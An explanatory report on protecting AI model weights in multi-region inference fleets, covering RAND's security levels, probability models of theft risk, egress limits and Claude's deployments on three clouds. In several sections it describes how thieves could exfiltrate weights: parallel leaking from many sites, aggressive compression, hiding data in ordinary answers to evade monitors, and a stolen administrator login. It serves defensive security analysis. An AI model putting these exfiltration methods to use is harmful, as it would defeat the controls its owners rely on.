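# Securing model weights across globally distributed inference fleets

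## What an inference fleet is and where the weights sit

An inference fleet is all the machines, in every location, that run a trained AI model to answer requests. ("Inference" means running a model, as distinct from training it.) Those machines need the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its owner. A company that serves one model from many data centres therefore puts its most valuable files in many places, often in buildings that belong to someone else.

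Weights need securing only if the model is closed, which RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines as being accessible only through controlled interfaces. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that guarding a particular copy is then pointless. Five researchers at the American think tank RAND and one at the security company Pattern Labs wrote that study, and its scale of security levels is now the one the field usually uses.

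### What a thief gets

A checkpoint is a saved, fixed version of the weights, stored as a set of files. Its size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. The owners of the leading closed models keep their parameter counts to themselves, so take an invented model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

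Storing each parameter in one byte, as is commonly done, would halve that. In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Two terabytes is hard to move across a network unnoticed, but it fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The weights alone would fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, the amount on a standard NVIDIA H100. A replica is one complete working copy of a model, usually spread over several chips, and a busy model needs many replicas.

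RAND worries about weights more than anything else a laboratory owns because a thief who has them can skip the cost of training a model. The study cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model. Those prices are old now, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one is what matters. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers this a weaker barrier because an engineer can memorize the architecture and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

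A thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. Some are trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests, and Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that whoever holds the weights can remove them. Others are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which a thief need not run. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's document of that name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable has broader blocking classifiers and is on general release, while Mythos is open only to invited organisations. If so, someone who stole the weights from a machine serving Fable would also have the weights of the restricted model.

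Stealing weights differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models over millions of exchanges, and says this made their development faster and cheaper. But a distiller gets an imitation and still has to pay to train it. According to the blog post, Anthropic expects each barrier against distillation to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

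### The life of one copy

A copy of the weights starts as a checkpoint that training software saves to storage attached to the training cluster. The owner later picks one checkpoint to release. The stored files are normally encrypted, with the keys in a key management service (KMS), a system that holds encryption keys and controls who or what may use them. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not from someone whose account may both read the files and use the key.

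The owner then copies the checkpoint over an encrypted connection to storage in each region where it wants to serve the model. The files are encrypted again on arrival, but each region adds another store with its own permissions and administrators. Laboratories publish little about this step, so this description follows the usual pattern in cloud computing and may not match any one company's practice.

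When a serving machine starts up, it fetches the weight files, decrypts them and places them in host memory, the ordinary memory beside the server's main processor. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system, or the layer beneath it that divides one physical machine among several customers, can normally read the weights there. The weights then cross a data link called PCIe into accelerator memory, the fast memory on the AI chip. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this transfer in detail. In an ordinary deployment, the link carries the weights unencrypted. The weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, and the chip reads them on every pass through the model without changing them.

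Owners can close some of these gaps with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators should be unable to read. TEEs usually come with attestation, a hardware-signed record of the software and configuration a machine is running. The owner can then set the KMS to release the key only after a machine produces an acceptable attestation. Running work inside TEEs is called confidential computing. Recent NVIDIA chips support it by encrypting traffic between host and chip and blocking access by the cloud company's software.

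Even then, the weights sit unencrypted in accelerator memory, because decrypting terabytes on every pass would slow the model too much. The hardware instead controls which programs may read them. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds roughly 10–20% delay and say that most inference runs without it. They have some reason to emphasise the gaps in existing protection, because they are proposing their own extra defence, which scrambles how weights are laid out in memory.

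### Training and serving

Jain and colleagues argue that serving exposes weights more than training does. During training, the weights change continually and stay within a few closely controlled clusters. An inference fleet keeps a fixed checkpoint on many kinds of rented hardware for long periods while it answers perhaps millions of requests. An attacker who can see only part of the memory can therefore return to the same weights day after day and piece the fragments together.

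Serving differs from training mainly in having more copies of the weights, farther from the laboratory. Those copies stay loaded for longer, and more of the people near them work for another company. But a training run also leaves fixed checkpoints in storage, and the finished one is worth as much as any copy in the fleet. Laboratories have also kept weights outside data centres. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected that to become rarer.

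### Owner, operator, user

An inference fleet involves three parties. The model owner, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, has the weights and wants to keep them secret. The operator runs the hardware or the cloud platform. The user sends requests and gets answers, and has no legitimate reason to access the weights. One company can be both owner and operator, as Google is when it serves Gemini from its own data centres.

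In a typical rental, the owner controls the software on the machines it rents, and the operator controls the building, the chips, the cables and the network shared with other tenants. Someone also has to run the control plane, the administrative systems that start machines across the fleet, configure them and grant access to them. Even if the control plane holds no weights, an attacker who takes it over may be able to start a new machine, give it permission to fetch the checkpoint, and read the weights there.

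Owners accept all this largely because they cannot get enough capacity in one place. In parts of the United States, it takes years to get power and a grid connection for a new data centre, and some counties have stopped construction altogether, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Companies therefore take chips where they can find them. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers, and warns that contracted capacity does not necessarily have power and permits.

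Owners also spread replicas across regions because nearby sites answer users sooner and, according to Brookings, lower bandwidth costs. Some countries' laws require certain data to stay within their borders. Many business customers already keep their data with one cloud company and would rather use a model there than send the data elsewhere. An owner with replicas on another continent can also keep serving if a site fails or is attacked. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

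But a site that helps with any of this also holds another copy of the weights. A site abroad also comes under another government, and Brookings notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate.

### Secrecy and integrity

Theft breaches confidentiality because someone reads the weights without authorization. Integrity is a separate property, which holds when the weights a machine runs are the ones the owner approved. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a policy proposal, includes both stealing a model's weights and maliciously modifying them in its definition of a critical safety incident.

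A thief needs to read only one copy of the weights, anywhere in the fleet, while a saboteur needs to alter either the particular replicas that serve the intended victims or the master checkpoint before it is distributed. Encryption alone does not prevent sabotage, since an outdated or altered checkpoint can be encrypted too. Thiergart expects sabotage to become the larger worry as rival countries' models catch up, because a state with an equally good model gains little by stealing another but might gain a lot by secretly damaging it.

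### RAND's yardstick

RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed to stop the matching category of attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from stolen passwords to military takeover.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of RAND's measures |
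|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access controls, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keys in a KMS, weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
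| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others believed nothing could much hinder a top state that had made a theft its priority. They also argued heatedly over whether capping the rate at which data leaves a system is a superb defence or a useless one. RAND set integrity aside and rated only protection against theft, so a high rating does not show that a fleet would resist tampering.

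It also fits a fleet awkwardly, because RAND calls for gathering all copies of the weights into a limited number of closely watched systems, starting at SL2, while serving from many regions spreads copies out. RAND warns that one extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough protection. By that reasoning, a fleet's security level is that of its least secure site holding readable weights, even if the laboratory's headquarters has reached a higher one.

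The conflict becomes acute at SL5. RAND exempted weights in production use from complete network isolation, because a model that serves the public has to be online. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. A year later, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, listed among the open questions whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first version of an SL5 standard for AI data centres.

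Most public estimates of laboratories' security levels come from outsiders. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4 and others well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, put them at about SL3 and credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run. Most recently, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Its article, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made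 its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

That objection is fair up to a point, but Anthropic's own account is close to the outsiders'. According to the security blog's summary of its August 2026 risk report, the company aims to protect against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. The company says no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those two groups. It expects protecting weights to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is not equally mature.

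## How theft exposure grows with copies, regions and staff: a worked example

Each extra site gives a thief another place to try, but how much this raises the risk of theft depends on what the sites have in common. A small probability model of an imaginary fleet shows this. Its inputs are illustrative because laboratories publish almost no data that could be used to estimate real values.

### Counting trust domains

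Suppose a company serves one model from n trust domains. A trust domain is a set of machines that one administrator, credential or break-in could expose together. Suppose also that each domain has a probability p of losing the weights in a given year, and that a break-in at one has no bearing on the others. All of them get through the year safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one loss is

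1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1% for one domain, 9.6% for ten and 33% for forty. The chance is close to n × p when n is small, then grows more slowly because a year with two thefts counts only once.

The choice of what to count affects the estimate more than the choice of formula. Replicas at a single site run the same software under the same administrators, so an intruder who can read one can probably read the rest. The thousandth replica therefore adds very little exposure, perhaps a few more technicians and some failed drives to destroy. Counting replicas instead of domains would make a site with a thousand of them appear almost certain to lose the weights within a year.

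It can be hard to say where one domain ends. Two regions of the same cloud are a single domain if one administrator's account has access to both. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that reach a serving machine from another customer's machine over a shared management network, so a domain can include hardware that the model's owner never rented.

Risk also grows with the time each domain holds the model. Ten domains that hold it for six months carry about as much risk as five that hold it for a year. A forgotten copy keeps adding to the risk until someone deletes it.

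### What the sites share

Real sites are not independent, because the same control plane usually manages many of them. Let q be the yearly probability that an attacker takes over the control plane and gets the weights that way. If p now covers only break-ins confined to one domain, the chance of a loss becomes

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

RAND's catalogue of past attacks includes cases where compromising one shared system exposed many organisations. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, intruders obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge login tokens, and used it to enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. In 2022, the Lapsus$ hacking group went through one of Okta's suppliers to breach Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and gained access to 366 of those companies. RAND does not list either attack as a theft of model weights, but both show why the formula needs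 q as a separate term.

With p held at 1%, the yearly chance of losing the weights comes out as follows:

| Trust domains | q = 0 | q = 2.5% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 34.8% | 36.4% |

For the company with ten domains and q at 5%, closing half the domains would cut the risk from 14.1% to 9.7%, while halving q would only cut it to 11.8%. With three domains, it is better to reduce q, because halving it would cut the risk from 7.8% to 5.4%, while closing one domain would only cut it to 6.9%. The total is about q + np, so as a rule of thumb it is better to reduce the larger term first.

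Closing a site loses computing capacity that the company may be unable to replace, while hardening the control plane mostly takes engineering time and slows operations. Risk cannot fall below q, so if q is 5%, even a company with a single site faces a risk of at least 5%.

Splitting the control plane in two does not by itself reduce the risk of theft. Each half of the fleet still holds the full weights, so if each new control plane is as easy to break into as the original, a thief has two chances to steal them instead of one.

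Sites can also share a flaw without sharing an administrator. RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported software vulnerabilities at any one time, and one of those might let them into every site that runs the same serving software. That risk belongs in q, because including it in each site's p and applying the formula to forty sites would count the same flaw forty times.

The yearly risk p also varies between domains. Suppose nine domains have a risk of 0.5% each and a tenth, perhaps a hurried expansion into a new provider's building, has 10%. Leaving q aside, the fleet's risk is 14.0%. Closing one of the low-risk domains lowers it to 13.5%, while closing the high-risk one lowers it to 4.4%. An average p hides this difference, so an owner deciding where to spend money needs a separate estimate for each domain, even a crude one.

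### People with access

The same arithmetic applies to staff. Suppose m people could each take the weights alone, and an attacker has a yearly probability r of bribing, blackmailing or successfully impersonating any given one of them. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. If r is 0.1%, that chance is 2.0% for twenty people, 9.5% for a hundred and 39% for five hundred.

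For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights, no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 100 run their own code on them through an interface that limits output. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Running a fleet increases the number of people with access because round-the-clock cover takes several shifts.

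Which term a person adds to depends on which sites their account can access. A technician who can reach one site adds to that site's p, while an engineer whose credentials work at all forty sites adds to q and is counted only once.

An owner can also keep m large and adopt a two-person rule, so that a thief needs two insiders. Twenty people make 190 possible pairs, and if r is independent for each person, the yearly chance that both members of some pair are compromised is about 0.02%, a hundredth of the figure without the rule. The real gain is smaller, because an attacker who has taken over one employee's laptop will try a colleague's next. RAND's SL4 measures address this by requiring a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that guards the weights, so that an intruder with two stolen accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

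### Outgoing data across the whole fleet

A thief working over a network has to move a very large file, which takes time that this example has so far ignored. The owner can slow the transfer with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of compressing AI models' answers, gives the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network, whatever the method. The time needed to extract a model is its size divided by the rate at which the thief can send it out.

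For SL4, RAND proposes hardware that limits how much data each protected installation can send out, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. The proposal allows several such installations, each with its own copy. For the hypothetical two-terabyte model, the limit would be 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief at one site would need twenty years to copy out the full weights.

But every site holds the same weights. A thief with access to several can take a different part from each and join the parts afterwards, so the time falls in proportion to the number of sites:

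time = size ÷ (sites × rate per site)

Under a limit that makes one site take twenty years to leak the whole model, twenty sites leak it in one year and forty in six months. RAND also advises owners to assume that the weights are effectively a tenth of their stored size, or less, since a thief can keep fewer bits of each number or take only part of the model. At a tenth, the thief needs only 200 gigabytes, which forty sites leak in about 18 days.

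If break-ins are independent, a thief is unlikely to be inside several sites at once. With ten domains, each with a 1% annual chance of a break-in, the chance that two or more are breached in the same year is about 0.4%. Most of the danger comes through q, because whoever controls the control plane may be able to reach every site at once. Splitting the control plane does help here, since fewer sites can then leak in parallel.

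Dividing one fleet-wide outbound allowance among the sites would keep the total from growing as sites are added, but could leave each site too little to serve its users. Forty sites sharing 100 gigabytes a year would get 2.5 gigabytes each, or about 80 bytes a second. That is roughly 20 tokens of plain text a second, less than one busy conversation can use. A limit built into hardware also prevents a quiet site from lending its share to a busy one, and a central system that reallocated the shares would give an attacker another system to take over. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues confines each area that holds weights to one building with its own outbound limit, and forbids direct network links between such areas. The fleet's total allowance still grows with each area added, unless the owner also caps the sum of the limits.

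A public service could stay within a fleet-wide upload limit only if it compressed its answers. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggested keeping the strong model inside the limit and putting a weaker, less sensitive model on both sides of it. The weaker model predicts the strong model's answer, so only the information needed to correct the prediction has to cross. His example is a 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for every person on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

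He gave the scheme a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance of being useful even without such a guarantee. He later added a note to the Alignment Forum copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, calling the scheme somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to favour smaller models. An experiment by Fabien Roger on the same page compressed small models' answers to less than 1 bit per token, but suggested that reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures.

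The difference matters for a two-terabyte model. Greenblatt estimated, from a public remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that GPT-4 was producing about 2 trillion tokens every six months. At four bytes per token, that output is 8 terabytes, four times the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token it is 250 gigabytes, still more than the 200 gigabytes an attacker would need to steal after RAND's discount. At 0.1 bits per token it is 25 gigabytes, and the limit starts to look useful.

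*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests a more drastic method, in which a small model, Anthropic's Haiku, drafts an answer and asks the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, so that Opus sends back only ten bits. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku then got between 7% and 72% right, depending on the test. The method is still some way from a service that customers would pay for, because Opus had the correct answers to consult while it replied, and on the easier tests Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

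### How compression shortens a theft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small a thief could make a stolen model. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold to run them cheaply, but those models must run fast without further processing. A thief can compress the weights further, into a file that is unusable until he rebuilds them and retrains the model for a while. This still costs far less than training a model from scratch.

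Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call the reduction 16-fold, though it is nearer 14-fold. Qwen2-7B, reduced to 1.52 bits and retrained on only 50 million tokens, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%.

The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. This estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers did not fully evaluate a rebuilt model. Their curves also suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal if the trend holds at that scale.

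To see what compression does to a theft, they assumed an intruder who has already taken over the serving system and can read the weights, but who cannot walk in and carry them out. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the data inside ordinary-looking answers. Each day the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing. Their upper estimates for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters give these times:

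| What the service sends to users | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |

For the text-only service, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%. It shortens the theft, which also gives the defender fewer days to catch it.

These figures assume 32-fold compression, about twice what the experiments achieved with little damage. At 16-fold, the times double. The model also assumes that the defender has the same daily chance of catching the intruder however hard the intruder works, and it leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines. It treats the whole service, with about 100 million daily users, as a single outlet. An intruder at one of twenty equal sites would have a twentieth of the traffic to hide in and would need about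 ten years instead of 188 days. An intruder who held the control plane would still need only 188 days.

Images multiply the outgoing data about fiftyfold. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, so that the limit on data leaving the machines with the weights can stay close to what text needs. Owners might also detect hidden data by comparing answers with what the approved model should have produced.

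The researchers tried three defences that alter the weights themselves. First they fine-tuned a model to make its weights harder to compress, which raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. Next they kept rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. In a fleet, giving each site its own arrangement might do the same for pieces stolen from different sites. But the researchers also found a mathematical way to return rearranged weights to a standard form, and making a single layer work again took little computing. Recovering a whole model looked much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief.

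The researchers preferred forensic watermarks. A watermark makes tiny changes to the weights that record where and when the owner installed that copy, down to the data centre or server. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second on an older NVIDIA chip, and the researchers could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less than the billion tokens they used to restore their own compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but an owner with forty sites could use it to identify which one to investigate. The owner would also have to keep track of forty slightly different copies when checking that each is genuine.

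### Whether one more site matters

A natural objection to this counting is that a thief needs only one copy, so once a model is in several places, one more copy should hardly matter.

Under the formula, adding a site changes the risk little if q is much larger than np, if one existing site is far weaker than the rest, or if the new copy sits in a domain that already has a thousand copies. The same is true when p is very high or very low. If an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at any given site, a second site raises the risk from 90% to 99%, and further sites add almost nothing. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the risk across forty sites is still only about 0.04%. RAND's experts held views close to both extremes about the most capable states, and on either view the number of sites matters little against those states. It matters a good deal against attackers between the extremes, who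 probably include ordinary criminals and industrial spies.

Attackers have limited budgets, so opening forty sites does not bring forty times as many attacks, and p at each site may fall as n rises. But a sensible attacker will look for the weakest site rather than spread the effort evenly, and the more sites a company opens in a hurry, the weaker its worst one is likely to be.

Limiting copies can also make it easier to monitor how a model is used, whatever the odds of theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a small number of physical locations because an inspector has to monitor every place that runs the model.

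Estimating p would take data on how often attackers try to reach the weights at each site and how often they would succeed. Staged attacks can help estimate the success rate, and RAND's SL4 measures include regular attempts by the defenders to steal their own weights. If no thefts occur in N domain-years, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/N. Showing that p is under 1% would therefore take about 300 domain-years without a theft, or seven and a half years across forty comparable sites.

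There is even less evidence about q, because a laboratory with one control plane adds only one year of evidence per year. Five laboratories with ten clean years each would show only that q is below about 6%. A useful estimate would have to draw on near misses, staged attacks on the control plane, and breaches of shared login and cloud systems such as those at Okta and Microsoft. It would also have to allow for unnoticed thefts, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

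## One developer on several clouds: Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft infrastructure

Anthropic sells its main commercial Claude models directly and through the three largest American cloud companies, on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, according to its February 2026 risk report. These sales channels are only a rough guide to where the weights are. In April, a customer's question on a Microsoft forum, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), reported that Claude bought through Azure still ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure. By June, Anthropic also offered a version that ran on Azure's machines, so selling through Azure now involves another set of copies of the weights.

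### Who runs the model on each cloud

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use Bedrock to call models from many developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer, and developers cannot access those accounts. (A cloud account holds machines, stored files and permissions, and by default nobody in one account can access what is in another.) Amazon's own team owns these accounts, each developer has one per region, and Amazon copies the developer's serving software into them, according to AWS's user guide for Bedrock.

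On Bedrock, Anthropic hands over the weights and Amazon handles everything after that. A stolen Anthropic engineer's login should therefore give no access there, but Anthropic's own precautions don't apply there either, so it has to rely on Amazon's. Amazon describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff cannot get in, though AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows exceptions for particular models. Amazon makes that promise on a page about customers' prompts and answers, so it is unclear who could read the weights.

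OpenAI moved onto Amazon's cloud in 2026. Amazon's description of Bedrock covers every developer, so OpenAI's staff should be unable to access a Bedrock copy of an OpenAI model, just as Anthropic's staff cannot access Bedrock copies of Claude. But OpenAI controls the serving software on machines it rents from Amazon to run its own service, so an assurance about Bedrock does not apply to those machines. One developer can have copies under both arrangements in the same cloud company's data centers.

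There is much less evidence for Google. Sondre states that Vertex AI runs Claude on Google's own machines in European regions, and quotes Anthropic documentation stating that no conversation data reaches Anthropic from Vertex or Bedrock. If so, Anthropic probably does not run the serving software on Vertex, but this inference rests on a second-hand quotation, which is weaker evidence than Amazon's account of its own service.

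Microsoft's arrangement differs from Amazon's and Google's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two versions of Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. In the Azure version, Microsoft's infrastructure receives the requests and its GPUs run the model (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), but Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference and is responsible for the service's reliability. This version launched with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other version runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and may process data outside Azure. Anthropic recommends it to customers who need every feature or a model not yet available on Azure.

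| Route | Whose machines | Who runs the serving software | Can Anthropic enter? | Can the cloud company enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Amazon's | Amazon | No, according to AWS | It owns the accounts, but says its operators have no access |
| Vertex AI | Google's, according to a customer | Probably Google | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Foundry, on Azure | Microsoft's | Anthropic | Yes, at least enough to run the service | Undisclosed |
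| Foundry, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Undisclosed | Anthropic | Yes | Depends on the supplier |

In these accounts, the companies do not disclose who holds the encryption keys to the weights, how many regions hold a copy, or whether the serving machines use confidential computing, all of which matter for preventing theft. Microsoft does name the hardware, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra systems, which belong to a generation that supports confidential computing, but that does not show that the feature is turned on.

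In the earlier probability model, each company that runs Claude itself adds a control plane with its own q. If three control planes each had an independent 2.5% yearly chance of giving up the weights, the chance of losing them through at least one would be 7.3%. In return, an outage or break-in at one company need not stop the others from serving Claude. On Azure, Anthropic's and Microsoft's systems overlap on a single copy of the weights, so an intruder might reach it through Anthropic's operations or Microsoft's platform, even if the other company is careful.

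### Keeping regions apart

Each cloud groups its data centres by area into regions, such as northern Virginia or Frankfurt. Whoever runs the model can set up the regions so that a break-in at one gives no access to the rest. Anthropic has not published its layout, so the steps below are ordinary cloud practice.

The first step is a separate account for each region, with its own administrators and service identities (the logins that programs use). An administrator in Frankfurt then has no login in Virginia. A shared login system can undo this separation unnoticed if it lets one person use their employee account to assume the administrator role in every region.

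Serving machines in one region should have no direct route to those in another, and the store that holds the checkpoint should accept requests only from machines on approved networks. Anthropic lists a similar control among its protections, which rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved locations even when the credentials are valid, so a thief can't use a stolen login from their own computer. This does not stop a thief who is already working from a machine inside the approved network.

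Each region also encrypts its copy of the checkpoint under its own key, in its own KMS. Cloud key services usually confine a key to one region by default. AWS also offers multi-region keys, which make it easier to move encrypted data between regions but remove this part of the separation. With separate keys, a leaked key exposes only one region's copy, and someone who has copied the encrypted files in Virginia cannot decrypt them with permissions for the Frankfurt key. But every region holds the same model, so a thief who gets one region's files and key has the whole model.

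The limits on the regional administrator therefore matter more than the border between regions. The administrator needs to restart machines, replace broken ones and read logs. None of these tasks requires permission to decrypt the checkpoint, so only the serving software can be given that permission. The administrator also should not be able to change the key's access rules, share the store with an outside account, turn off logging or raise the egress limit. An owner can put those changes under a central policy that the regional account cannot edit, and require two people for each change.

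Someone who can restart a serving machine may still be able to get the weights by choosing what software it starts with, because the machine has permission to decrypt them. The owner therefore also has to control which software may run in the serving role. A top-level account is still needed to create the regional accounts and write the central policy. Anyone who takes over that account can grant themselves access everywhere, so isolating the regions does not change that part of q.

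### What moves when a request changes region

Cloud companies often send a request to another region when the nearest one is busy. A replica already running there answers it, so the weights do not move. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, and the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples is 50 million times larger, so nobody would fetch the model to answer a single request.

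The operator can therefore route requests only to regions where it has already placed a copy of the weights, so offering more destinations means storing the weights in more regions. For Claude on Azure, customers choose between "Global" processing and a zone limited to the United States. This choice determines where their prompts may go but doesn't change which regions hold the weights.

Pressure to keep data in a region can, however, add copies of a model's weights. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude on Azure had no European zone in July 2026, and quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Claude through Foundry. Automatic safeguards can also send flagged content outside Azure to Anthropic for review. To win over such a bank, Anthropic and Microsoft would need enough replicas in Europe to handle European demand without relying on other regions. Protecting the bank's data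 this way would increase the number of places from which someone could steal the model.

Permission to call a model can be regional too. Braintrust's *Bedrock authorization errors with regional access* (2026), a software vendor's help page, reproduces the error AWS returned to a customer whose login lacked permission to call Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Ohio region. The fix was to add permission for each region that might receive the request. These permissions let a customer query the model but give no access to the weight files, so they are not evidence of how well Amazon separates the copies.

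### A stolen regional credential

Stealing a credential for calling Claude and stealing one for administering its machines lead to very different losses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key for calling Anthropic's models. They had access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks and got answers from it but no weights. Anthropic closed the route the same day it found out.

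Now suppose instead that a thief steals an administrator's login for one region of an imaginary ten-region fleet. The model is two terabytes, each region can send out at most one gigabit per second, and the login works for an hour before it demands a fresh authentication. (Anthropic requires hourly re-authentication for its privileged cloud accounts. The other figures are invented.)

Without isolation, one account covers all ten regions, and any administrator may use the one key. At one gigabit per second, a region can leak 450 gigabytes in an hour, less than a quarter of the model. But this thief can take a different tenth of the model from each region at once:

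2,000 GB ÷ (10 × 450 GB per hour) ≈ 0.44 hours

The theft takes about 27 minutes, so it finishes well before the login expires. The thief can also look for the region with the weakest monitoring, wherever the login came from. When the owner notices the theft, it has to distrust everything that login could have changed in all ten regions.

If the regions are isolated, the stolen login gives access to only one. If administrators there could still decrypt the checkpoint, copying all of it would take about four and a half hours, so the thief would have to authenticate again several times. If administrators aren't allowed to decrypt it, the thief must first take over a serving machine or get altered software onto one. Meanwhile, the owner can shut that region down, replace its key and logins, and keep serving from the other nine.

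Isolating the regions does not fully protect the model. RAND advises owners to assume that a thief can compress the weights to a tenth of their size. The thief would then need to move only 200 gigabytes, which could leave a single region in about 27 minutes because the egress limit in this example is too loose. Isolation also does not by itself make a first theft less likely, as long as a login from any one of the ten regions is enough to read the weights. The owner has to ensure that a regional login is not enough. Isolation does slow the thief down and contain the damage, which matters more against sabotage, where the attacker may aim to alter every copy.

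### What Anthropic says it defends against

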